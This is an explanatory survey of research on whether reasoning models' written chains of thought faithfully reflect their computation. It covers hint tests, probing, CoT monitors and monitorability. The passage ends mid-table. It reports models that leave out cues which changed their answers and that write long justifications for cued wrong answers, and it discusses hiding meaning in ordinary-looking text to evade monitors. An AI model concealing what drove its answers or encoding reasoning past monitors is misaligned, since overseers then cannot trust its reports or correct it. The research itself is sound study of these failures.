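# Do reasoning models compute what they write? Faithful reasoning text, readable algorithms and explicit specification

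## Reasoning models, their written reasoning and the computation underneath

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long intermediate text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives its answer. In the trace, the model usually restates the problem, tries an approach, checks it, and sometimes drops it and starts again. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first model to show how much writing a trace could help with hard problems, but OpenAI kept its traces private. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, was the first highly capable reasoning model whose traces anyone could read, as Marjanović, Patel and colleagues note in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025).

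Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, gives an example in which a model is asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. Before answering, the model writes that it will use Euclid's algorithm, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainder. Dividing 1071 by 462 leaves 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and dividing 147 by 21 leaves nothing, so the answer is 21.

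Those lines may be a record of how the model got to 21, but they are output, just as the answer is. A network that can write out Euclid's algorithm might still reach 21 some other way. To find out, we need to know something about what the network does between one word and the next.

### One token at a time

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A forward pass is one run through a transformer's layers, and it produces one token.

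The network starts by turning each token of the text so far into a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model. The lists then pass through a series of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, a step called attention scores how much each earlier token matters to the token at each position, and mixes in information from the earlier tokens according to those scores. A second step then transforms each position's list on its own. After the last layer, the network converts the list at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities.

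Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, and they change with every input. The model's weights, the billions of numbers learned during training, stay fixed while the model is in use.

The software then appends the new token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. (In practice it stores results for the earlier positions, which saves time and changes nothing else.) A trace of ten thousand tokens takes ten thousand forward passes, and the same loop produces the answer. *what is reasoning*, a developer's blog post, shows this in gpt-oss, a pair of models from OpenAI that anyone can download. Their trace is ordinary generated text between special marker tokens, and separate software uses the markers to send the trace and the answer to different places.

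Within this loop, information moves only upward through the layers. A layer can use only what earlier positions had computed by the same depth, so a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many steps can follow one another in a single pass. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes written steps as external memory that extends the computation past this limit. That is a good reason to expect some traces to be part of the computation. Still, the network runs through a few dozen layers for every token it writes, which leaves plenty of room for computation that nobody sees.

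The loop also lets researchers experiment on a model by stopping it, editing its trace and restarting it. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii, points out that the restarted model cannot distinguish the edited trace from its own.

### How developers train a model to reason

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then shapes how it responds. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training process for a fully open family of models. Training the 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, with roughly 47 days for pretraining and related stages and 9 for post-training. The post-training had three stages, in an order that many developers follow with variations.

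In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to predict good responses to prompts, token by token. For a reasoning model, these responses include long traces, so the model first learns to write traces by imitating them. Preference training comes next. In a common method called direct preference optimization, the model trains on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, and learns to favour the chosen kind (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026).

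The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, and a fixed rule scores each attempt, for example by comparing a numerical answer with the known solution or running a program against tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists the method's independence from human feedback as an advantage.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the details of such a reward. For an experimental model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company skipped the first two stages and went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. Each response earned a reward with two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the trace and the answer between the right tags. The training algorithm then compared each response with the others in its group:

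*advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards*

Suppose all 16 responses have the right format and 4 have the right answer. Those 4 each get an advantage of about +1.73, and the other 12 each get about −0.58. Training makes the correct responses more probable and the incorrect ones less probable, and this applies to the trace as well as the answer.

This training raised the model's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew much longer, and it began to write "wait" and go back over its own steps. But the reward formula does not depend on whether the trace is true. A response with the right answer gets the same reward even if it contains a false step or its trace has little to do with how the network found the answer. Training therefore favors accurate traces only so far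 as accurate steps help to produce correct answers.

Developers often select or reward other features of the trace. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so for the released DeepSeek-R1 the company added thousands of readable examples and a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly lowered performance. In a later stage, the helpfulness reward scored only the final summary, while the harmlessness reward also scored the trace. *open weight training practices and implications for cot*, a review on the forum LessWrong, found similar practices elsewhere. Qwen3's developers discarded training traces that showed guesswork or contradicted their final answer, and MiniMax-M1's developers trained the trace heavily against a learned reward model. The Qwen3 filter comes closest to checking whether a trace is true, but it compares one piece of text with another,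 and none of these measures compares the text with the model's activations.

OpenAI chose not to put direct training pressure on the reasoning trace in gpt-oss. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it had found that a model under direct pressure not to have "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. Avoiding this pressure takes some care. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts that, by Anthropic's own report on its model Claude Mythos, a technical error exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected two other models.

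### The raw trace and the summary

Most people who use a reasoning model never see its trace. Anthropic's documentation, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, says no setting returns the raw text. A different model writes a summary, which on the newer models is hidden unless a developer requests it. The lines about 1071 and 462 are such a summary. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement. The customer pays for the reasoning tokens, which can number from a few hundred to tens of thousands, and can request a summary of them. Google also returns summaries, which its *Gemini thinking* calls thought summaries.

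A summary of a reasoning trace can introduce its own errors. It can omit the one step that mattered or make muddled reasoning look like a neat argument. A factor missing from the summary may therefore still appear in the trace, and a sensible summary is not evidence that the trace made sense. For this reason, "reasoning trace" here means the raw text, and faithfulness refers to that text.

Outside researchers can get raw traces from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* sets out how software should return the gpt-oss traces and notes that the company's hosted models do not offer raw traces. Because researchers rely on open models, much of the public evidence comes from systems smaller or older than the ones most people use.

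### What counts as an algorithm

Asking how a network "really" got an answer can mean several things. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr separated them into three levels, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to language models. The computational level concerns what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution is. The algorithmic level concerns which representations and steps the system uses to solve it. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. For a language model, researchers usually take these parts to be the network's weights and units, not the chips it runs on.

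The greatest common divisor shows why the levels need separating. The computational level specifies only that the inputs 1071 and 462 give the output 21. Euclid's algorithm computes this through the remainders 147 and 21. Another procedure factors both numbers into primes, 3 × 3 × 7 × 17 and 2 × 3 × 7 × 11, and multiplies the ones they share. Both procedures always give 21, so checking answers can't distinguish them. Their intermediate results differ, since only Euclid's algorithm produces 147.

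An algorithm, then, is a finite procedure with named intermediate states. The requirement that it be a finite procedure is standard. University of Washington's *Algorithm*, a set of course notes, lists five properties from Donald Knuth: the procedure ends after finitely many steps, every step is precisely defined, it takes an input, it gives an output, and its steps are simple enough for whoever executes them to perform. Naming the intermediate states makes a claim about a network testable. If a network runs Euclid's algorithm, the intermediate value 147 should appear somewhere inside it, and changing that value should change the answer.

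A model's behaviour alone can sometimes rule out an algorithm. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, an older model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. Counting one by one is no harder for 29 letters than for 30, so GPT-4 was not simply counting. It probably did better on 30 because that number is more common in text, and a model trained to predict text tends to output common numbers. Identifying the algorithm it did use is harder, and researchers usually examine the activations to do it.

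### Probes, activation patching and steering vectors

A model that completes "The currency of the country whose capital is Lima is the" with "sol" may have worked in two steps, from Lima to Peru and from Peru to the sol, or it may have used a direct link between Lima and the sol that it learned during training. The word "Peru" appears nowhere in the text, so evidence that the model used the two steps has to come from inside the model.

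A probe is a small classifier that predicts a quantity from a model's activations. A researcher runs the model on many sentences of this sort, records the activations at one layer, labels each record with the correct country and trains the classifier to predict the country. If it succeeds on new sentences, information about the country is present at that layer. But the model may not have identified the country itself, since a classifier that finds only "Lima" in the activations can learn that Lima goes with Peru. The model also may not use the information the probe finds. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which LLaMA-2 models reliably recalled the linking item in questions like this one but often failed to apply it to the second step.

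Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the model on the same sentence with Tokyo in place of Lima and saves the activations at one layer and position. The researcher then runs the Lima sentence and replaces the activations at that spot with the saved ones. If the model now writes "yen", later layers rely on those activations. By a late layer, however, the saved activations may already represent "yen" and not "Japan". To distinguish the two, the researcher can take the replacement from a sentence about the language of the country whose capital is Tokyo. If the Lima sentence still ends in "yen", the patched activations probably represented Japan.

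A steering vector is a direction that the researcher adds to the activations, whereas patching replaces them. To build one, the researcher averages the activations over many sentences about Japan, does the same for Peru, and subtracts the second average from the first. If the network represents countries along that direction, adding the vector during the Lima sentence should push the model toward "yen". *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) applies this technique to two smaller models that DeepSeek trained to reproduce the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. However, a large enough push can change the output by driving the activations outside their normal range, and the result is then weak evidence of how the model ordinarily works.

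### Three questions about a trace

A trace is faithful, roughly, if it agrees with the computation that produced the answer. The first question is whether the traces of reasoning models are faithful. In the example of 1071 and 462, this means asking whether the network computed and used the 147 that it wrote. If it did not, it reached its answer some other way, and the second question is whether researchers can infer the algorithm from the text, the behaviour and the activations together. That work is slow even for a sentence about Lima. The third question is whether developers would do better to specify the procedure beforehand, in the prompt, in outside code or in the network itself, or whether that would only move the part nobody understands somewhere else.

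## What it means for stated reasoning to be faithful

Researchers were arguing about faithful explanations before reasoning models existed. Many of the systems they studied classified text, and a separate method supplied the explanation, for instance by highlighting the words that mattered most. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that the field often confused plausible explanations, which people find convincing, with faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output.

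Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation describes the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction, and people are less likely to notice this when the explanation is more convincing.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions because they would trust the model more when the highlighting looked sensible, even though the highlighted words played no part in the output. Reasoning traces could help people in the same way. If traces tend to look messier when the answer is wrong, a reader can use them to judge answers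 without learning anything about how the model works.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human judgements of an explanation's quality from any test of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful by reading it would already understand the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude comparison with the correct answers, since a faithful explanation of a wrong answer has to include whatever went wrong.

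That leaves the model's behaviour and its internals. Some tests of behaviour assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption but don't defend it. Computing the greatest common divisor is a counterexample. If a network finds the divisor by factoring but its trace describes Euclid's algorithm, the algorithm in the trace would give the same answers as the network, and the trace would still be unfaithful.

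### Disclosure, dependence and correspondence

Given a prompt *x*, the model draws a trace *r* from a distribution P(*r* | *x*), then draws an answer *y* from P(*y* | *x*, *r*). Something in the prompt can therefore influence the answer directly or through the trace. The blogger nostalgebraist's *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* calls it naive to picture a single chain from question to trace to answer. Because there are two routes, "reflects how the model reached its output" can mean several things.

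**Disclosure** means that the trace mentions the factors that changed the answer. If a user adds "I think it's C" to a question and the model switches to C, the trace should mention the user's remark. Formally, if P(*y* | *x*) differs from P(*y* | *x* without *f*) for some factor *f*, then the trace *r* should mention *f*. The model writes a new trace each time, so the comparison includes both the factor's effect through the trace and its direct effect on the answer. Disclosure is a fairly weak requirement, because a trace could quote the user's remark and dismiss it even though the remark changed the answer.

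**Dependence** means that changing the trace would change the answer. To test for it, an experimenter keeps the prompt *x*, replaces the trace *r* with an edited trace *r*′, and checks whether P(*y* | *x*, *r*′) differs from P(*y* | *x*, *r*). The difference can be large or small, and an answer can depend on only some of the steps. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Lanham and colleagues used dependence as a proxy for faithfulness in 2023.

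**Correspondence** means that the steps in the trace match quantities the network computes and uses. In the greatest common divisor example, if we replace the encoded 147 with 154, a network running Euclid's algorithm should answer 154, because 154 divides 462 exactly.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness in nearly this way. One of its experiments shows why finding the quantity in the activations isn't enough. The researchers had DeepSeek-14B, a small reasoning model, reread its own analyses of possible security flaws in computer code, and they trained probes on its activations. The probes detected which kinds of step an analysis contained, scoring 0.84 to 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but classifiers given only the text did about as well. A trace is part of the network's input,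 so the activations will encode much of its content whether or not the network uses it.

Other papers define faithfulness differently. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, require that the trace contain the relevant information, that it play a causal role, and that the prompt affect the answer only through the trace. The last condition is stricter than requiring the answer to depend on the trace, since an answer can depend on the trace and also directly on the prompt. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures how much seeing the trace for one question, along with its answer, improves a second model's predictions of the answer to a similar question. Readers therefore need to know which test produced a faithfulness score to interpret it.

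### Five people who write down their reasoning

Human examples make it easier to see how these properties come apart.

A student remembers the answer to an exam question from last year. She writes a valid proof and puts the remembered answer at the bottom. The proof doesn't mention that she remembered the answer, and a mistake in the proof would not have changed her answer. She worked out the steps, but she didn't use them to get the answer.

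An accountant does a long calculation in private shorthand, consulting the notes at every line. The notes record everything that matters, and the total depends on them, but only the accountant can read them.

An admissions officer scores applicants on five criteria, adds up the scores and admits everyone whose total is above a threshold. Without noticing, he scores applicants from his old school a little higher on every criterion. The decision depends on the scores he writes down and adds up, but the school appears nowhere in what he writes.

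A shopper adds up a bill in her head, forgets to carry a one, and afterwards writes down exactly what she did, including the mistake. Her account is accurate, but she had the total before she wrote anything.

Suppose a clerk remembers figures by writing a shopping list in which each item stands for a digit. He needs the list to get his total. Anyone can read it, but they wouldn't learn from it what he was calculating.

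| Case | Disclosure | Dependence | Correspondence | Legible | Correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student with a remembered answer | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accountant's private shorthand | Yes, in code | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Admissions officer's hidden bias | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sum only |
| Shopper's account of her slip | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clerk's coded shopping list | No | Yes | No | Yes | None stated |

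Some of these cases have rough counterparts in language models. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their traces but still gave coherent answers. That would resemble the accountant's shorthand if the answers depended on the strange passages. *r1 cot illegibility revisited* reran the experiment on R1 through a different hosting provider and found far less gibberish, so some of it may have come from how the first provider ran the model.

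*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a case partly like the admissions officer's. The experimenters looked for internal concepts that a model used both when it answered directly and when it wrote a trace, then removed those concepts and measured how much the answer's probability fell. Some of the concepts that mattered to the answer never appeared in the trace.

The clerk's shopping list is the most worrying case for anyone who monitors models, because it looks like ordinary text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, consider whether a model could give its tokens meanings that people can't decode. They think current models mostly use words with their ordinary meanings, because pretraining on human text strongly biases them toward doing so. If so, this is a result of training so far, and the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

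### Legibility, monitorability and correct steps

A trace is legible if a human reader can follow it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade traces for legibility from 0 to 4, where 0 is gibberish or the wrong language and 4 is easy to follow throughout. Confused or mistaken reasoning can still score 4. They also graded coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same answer. The accountant's notes would score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

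Five models averaged between 97% and nearly 100% for legibility and between 95% and 99% for coverage. But the student's proof would also get full marks on both, because the grader reads only the text. Emmons and colleagues say their scores don't measure faithfulness, and they test only on hard problems, where they expect the model to need its trace.

Legibility also depends on the reader, because a trace can be clear in every sentence and still skip steps that a weaker reader needs. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested whether weaker models could finish a problem from partial traces written by 12 reasoning models. The larger gpt-oss model was the most accurate of the 12, but its traces ranked eleventh for helping the weaker models. Emmons and colleagues had given the same model 99.7% for legibility.

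Monitorability is about what an observer can work out from a trace. Li and colleagues call a behaviour monitorable if a monitor detects it more accurately than a simple baseline, on cases the monitor's designers set aside for testing. Whether a trace is monitorable therefore depends on the monitor and the behaviour.

In a study of security flaws, a jury of three OpenAI models voted on whether DeepSeek-14B's analyses were correct, partly correct or incorrect. Even with the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer, the jury matched the human labels only 42% of the time. Calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. The jury often gave too much credit to a coherent story. Some evidence did suggest that the network used what it wrote about. When the researchers suppressed an internal direction linked to identifying a vulnerability, 15 of 59 verdicts changed, compared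 with 5 to 11 for random directions. That difference is suggestive at best, but the jury's failure doesn't show that the traces were unfaithful.

Monitors can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the trace. In a second study, Li and colleagues told the model that an expert favoured a wrong answer, and a monitor correctly sorted all 22 test cases into those where the model had switched its answer and those where it hadn't. A rule that used only the final answer did just as well.

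The correctness of the steps is another separate property, and a correct answer doesn't guarantee it. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on artificial school mathematics problems whose every step a program could check. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of those traces had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, an error that is hard to spot by eye.

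Puduppully and colleagues state that this does not measure faithfulness. An invalid trace with a correct answer does suggest that the network didn't follow the written steps exactly. But a network that computes a wrong value and writes it down is being faithful, just as the shopper's mistaken sum is an accurate record of what she did.

### The argument that a trace is not an explanation

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case against reading traces as explanations. A November 2026 revision (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states the argument more carefully. The argument has roughly four premises, though the paper doesn't number them.

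The argument starts from the standard that a trace explains an answer only if it is faithful. In the revision, a faithful trace describes a correct causal abstraction of the computation, meaning a simplified causal model that gets the important parts right. This requires that the steps matter to the conclusion, that the conclusion depends on the reasoning, and that the trace discloses every critical cause. To test whether a step matters, one replaces it with its negation and checks whether the answer changes. The standard roughly combines disclosure, dependence and correspondence.

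It also includes soundness, which means following correct standards of reasoning. The 2025 paper defined a faithful explanation as one that is both procedurally correct and accurate, which would make the shopper's honest account of her slip unfaithful. The revision acknowledges that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly, but still lists all the criteria as jointly necessary. The soundness requirement looks like a leftover from the earlier version, and the rest of the argument works without it.

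The next premise is that traces often fail the standard. Sometimes a trace doesn't mention a hint or other bias in the prompt that changed the answer. Sometimes it gives a triangle's longest side as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment. And sometimes it describes the textbook method when the network took a memorised shortcut. The revision no longer treats these failures as equally bad. It calls the unmentioned bias actively misleading, but describes the trace that hides a shortcut as lossy, not false.

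Barez and colleagues argue that the problem comes partly from the architecture, so better training may not remove it. A transformer does many things in parallel, whereas text is a single sequence. It may also compute the same result in several ways. For example, a model can still give 12 as the square root of 144 after the line "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted from its trace.

This is the weakest premise. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes mainly from smaller models. Parallel computation explains why a trace must leave something out, but not why it would leave out the parts that matter most. A meeting summary can leave out nearly everything that was said and still accurately report why a decision was made.

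The last premise is that readers usually can't tell a faithful trace from an unfaithful one by reading it. The corrected triangle is an exception because its inconsistency appears in the text. A hidden shortcut can leave no sign in the text, and finding it requires access to the activations.

From these premises, Barez and colleagues conclude that a trace needs further verification before anyone treats it as an explanation, and they say many researchers skip this step. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the trace accurately describes the computation. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did so. The 2025 version had reported about 25%, using a looser criterion. The new figure is still rough, because GPT-4o's classifications were within one level of the researchers' own, on a five-level scale, for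 only 80% of the 100 papers they classified by hand.

Barez and colleagues reject the objection that it's unfair to demand more of a model than of people, who also rationalise. They argue that we can check a professional's account against documents and other evidence, which people often don't do with traces. They add that training can push a model to hide things, and that researchers may inspect a model's activations in ways nobody may inspect a person's thoughts. I think these points justify the standard, but they don't show that a trace is worthless when it falls short.

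### Whether a partial record is enough

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a trace doesn't have to disclose every critical cause, at least when the purpose is to monitor a model for dangerous behaviour. It sees the trace as a scratchpad for work the model can't easily do otherwise, so what matters is whether the trace contains enough to reveal the behaviour.

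METR gives the example of a model that secretly receives the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In its trace, the model claims it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 and 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The trace is false about where the numbers came from, so it fails on disclosure. But it contains the whole calculation, and any reader would realise that something odd was going on. METR calls such a trace faithful in a relaxed sense.

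To test the idea, METR gave models clues to problems they couldn't otherwise solve. Some clues were too complex to use without written work. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three where the model plausibly hid both the clue and the steps it took to work it out. A separate model that read the traces caught 99.3% of clue use overall and wrongly flagged about 4% of honest solutions. These results support the reply well for the 2025 models METR tested. They are weaker evidence about a model with a strong reason to hide its reasoning. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues.

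In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) deny a different premise, that traces often fail the standard. Much of the evidence for that premise consists of traces that omit a hint. They argue that an omission may show only that the trace is incomplete, as any short account of a distributed computation must be.

They support this by separately measuring how a hint affects the answer directly and how it does so through the trace. For the direct effect, they add the hint to the prompt but keep the trace that the model wrote without it. For the indirect effect, they remove the hint from the prompt but keep the trace that the model wrote with it. In many of their tests, traces that never mentioned the hint still carried part of its effect. Like the admissions officer's score sheet, these traces contributed to the answer. One weakness is that the automated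 judge that decided whether a trace mentioned the hint was often wrong.

I don't think this makes the trace an adequate explanation. A rejected applicant wants to know about the officer's old school, even if the bias worked through the scores. Under the revision by Barez and colleagues, a trace has to report only the critical causes, not every internal computation, and a factor that flips the answer is surely one of those causes. Zaman and Srivastava do show, however, that a trace's failure to mention a hint is poor evidence that the rest of the trace is false.

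METR's reply is stronger because it considers a different purpose for the trace. The revision largely accepts this reply, agreeing that a monitor can benefit from a trace as long as it contains some information about malicious intent. Jacovi and Goldberg had made a similar recommendation in 2020. They expected no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and suggested asking when one is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task.

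How far to trust a partial record of a model's reasoning depends on why the model wrote it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks where a model needs to write out its reasoning from tasks where it only tends to. A change in training could remove the tendency. The need is harder to remove, because a transformer can do only a limited number of steps in one forward pass. But even on a hard task, the need guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the trace, and the incriminating part may be short enough for the model to compute in its activations without writing it down.

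## Whether models disclose what changed their answer

Most claims that reasoning traces are unfaithful rest on one kind of experiment, the hint test. The experimenter adds something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, and so knows what the trace should mention. The test measures whether the trace mentions it, which requires no access to the model's activations.

### The hint test

The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, then asks the question again with a cue that points to a different option. The cue might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours (C), a tag that looks like part of an answer key, or a few lines of leaked grading code. If the answer changes to (C), the experimenter checks whether the second trace mentions the cue. The experimenter excludes cases where the answer stays the same or changes to some other option, because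 the cue did not produce that answer.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions (the numbers are invented). With the cue, 200 answers change to the cued option, 40 change to one of the other two options, and 760 stay the same. The traces for 90 of those 200 answers mention the cue, so the raw disclosure rate is 90 / 200, or 45%.

Some answers would have moved without any cue, because the software picks tokens at random. The 40 moves to uncued options give an idea of how many. They work out at 20 for each of the two options, so about 20 of the moves to the cued option were probably chance too. A trace can't disclose an influence that wasn't there, so the corrected rate leaves those 20 out and comes to 90 / 180, or 50%. In general:

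*corrected rate = mentions / (moves to the cued option − moves to other options / (number of options − 2))*

This assumes that when a model changes its answer by chance, it is equally likely to switch to any of the other options, and that its reasoning trace never mentions the cue in those cases. The first assumption fails when the cue points to the correct answer, because a model that got a question wrong and tries again is more likely to pick the right option than another wrong one.

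### From Turpin to the first reasoning models

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they used similar prompts that differed in one biasing feature, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers. The feature changed the models' answers, but the written explanations did not mention it.

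Those models were not reasoning models. In the first comparison of the two kinds, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time when the cue had changed its answer, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic then published the most cited result, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Anthropic's summary, across six kinds of cue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1 on more worrying cues, such as one that told the model it had gained unauthorized access to the system and gave it the answer. Traces that left out the cue were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it to be brief.

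Chen and colleagues tried to raise the disclosure rate by training Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, where it would need its trace more. Disclosure rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects, and at 20% on GPQA, graduate-level science questions. In another experiment, they rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that the cues pointed to. It learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings it mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time. Instead, it often wrote a long argument for the wrong answer.

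### Tests on more models and other cues

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. The text cues changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning trace acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those cases (uncorrected for chance). The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference. The kind of cue mattered more than size. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the cues presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those saying the model had picked the cued option in an earlier conversation.

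Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for keywords. About 87.5% of traces referred to the cue, against 28.6% of final answers, so someone who reads only the answer will miss most of the disclosures. For the larger gpt-oss model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this to mean that models suppress in the answer what they recognise in the trace. The gap may also arise because the prompt asked the model to select exactly one option, and a short answer leaves out nearly everything in the trace.

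Disclosure also depends on whether the cue is correct. *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases, but acknowledged fewer than 2% of helpful hints. It still seemed to use the helpful hints, because it rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had one.

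A LessWrong post, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, found the same pattern in all thirty models it covers. By its main measure, the typical model disclosed incorrect hints 34 percentage points more often than correct ones. Some of that gap arose because models sometimes moved to the right answer by chance. In the invented example, the corrected rate would be 64% if 60 of the 200 moves were due to chance instead of 20. The post's author therefore asked each question several more times without the hint and dropped every question the model ever got right that way. The gap shrank to 19 points but remained for every model.

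The same post corrects a claim in Anthropic's own reports on its models. The reports had said that hint tests no longer worked because newer models had mostly stopped using the hints, but every model in the post still followed some of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints fairly often and rarely mentioned them, though this finding is based only on summaries of their traces.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much lower disclosure rate from 9,154 trials on 11 models. Under ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. When asked afterwards, they said they had noticed it in 99.4% of cases. Mehta concludes that models see the hints and choose not to report them.

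The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Mehta counted every trial, including those where the hint had no effect. In one such trial, a tag marks "General Development Plan" as the meaning of GDP, and the model answers "Gross Domestic Product" without mentioning the tag. This trial counts against the model, although the tag didn't change its answer. Excluding trials in which Mehta told models to report hints, 3,008 responses in the main experiment did not mention the hint, and only 382 of those gave the hinted answer. The follow-up question was also leading. When Mehta told models to check for hints in questions that had none, they still reported hints in 68.2% of trials.

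Researchers disagree about whether a trace is unfaithful if it omits a cue that didn't change the answer. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer in 67–76% of cases, and treats an unmentioned cue in those cases as hidden unfaithfulness. A monitor may well want to know about every suspicious cue, but omitting one that had no effect doesn't hide anything that changed the answer.

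In all these tests the cue is part of the question, but a model working as an agent comes across cues in the files and email it reads for its user. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) introduces FACE-Eval, a test for this situation. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model learns which way its user leans politically. The cue is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material from which the model has to infer them. In both cases, the same text appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email.

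Gema and colleagues count a trace as disclosing only if it states an intention to tailor the answer; mentioning the cue is not enough. All 15 open-weight models met this standard less often when the cue came through a tool, with drops of 8 to 77 percentage points. They also met it less often with raw material than with a summary. Instructing the models to attribute each piece of information to its source did not reliably help.

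Some of the gap may be coincidence rather than concealment. Each scenario has two sides, so an answer can match the user's view by accident. Gema and colleagues keep only the cases where the model took no firm position without the cue, which reduces accidental matches, but they don't subtract the rest. Answers matched the user's view 58% of the time when the cue was a summary in the user's message and 43% when it was raw material from a tool. If the tool cues had less influence, accidental matches would make up more of the tool cases, and the model would have less influence to disclose in them.

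### Why the rates differ so much

DeepSeek-R1 appears in five of these studies, and its rates run from almost nothing to almost everything.

| Study | What counts as disclosure | Rate for R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | The trace describes the influence of a cue that changed the answer | 59% |
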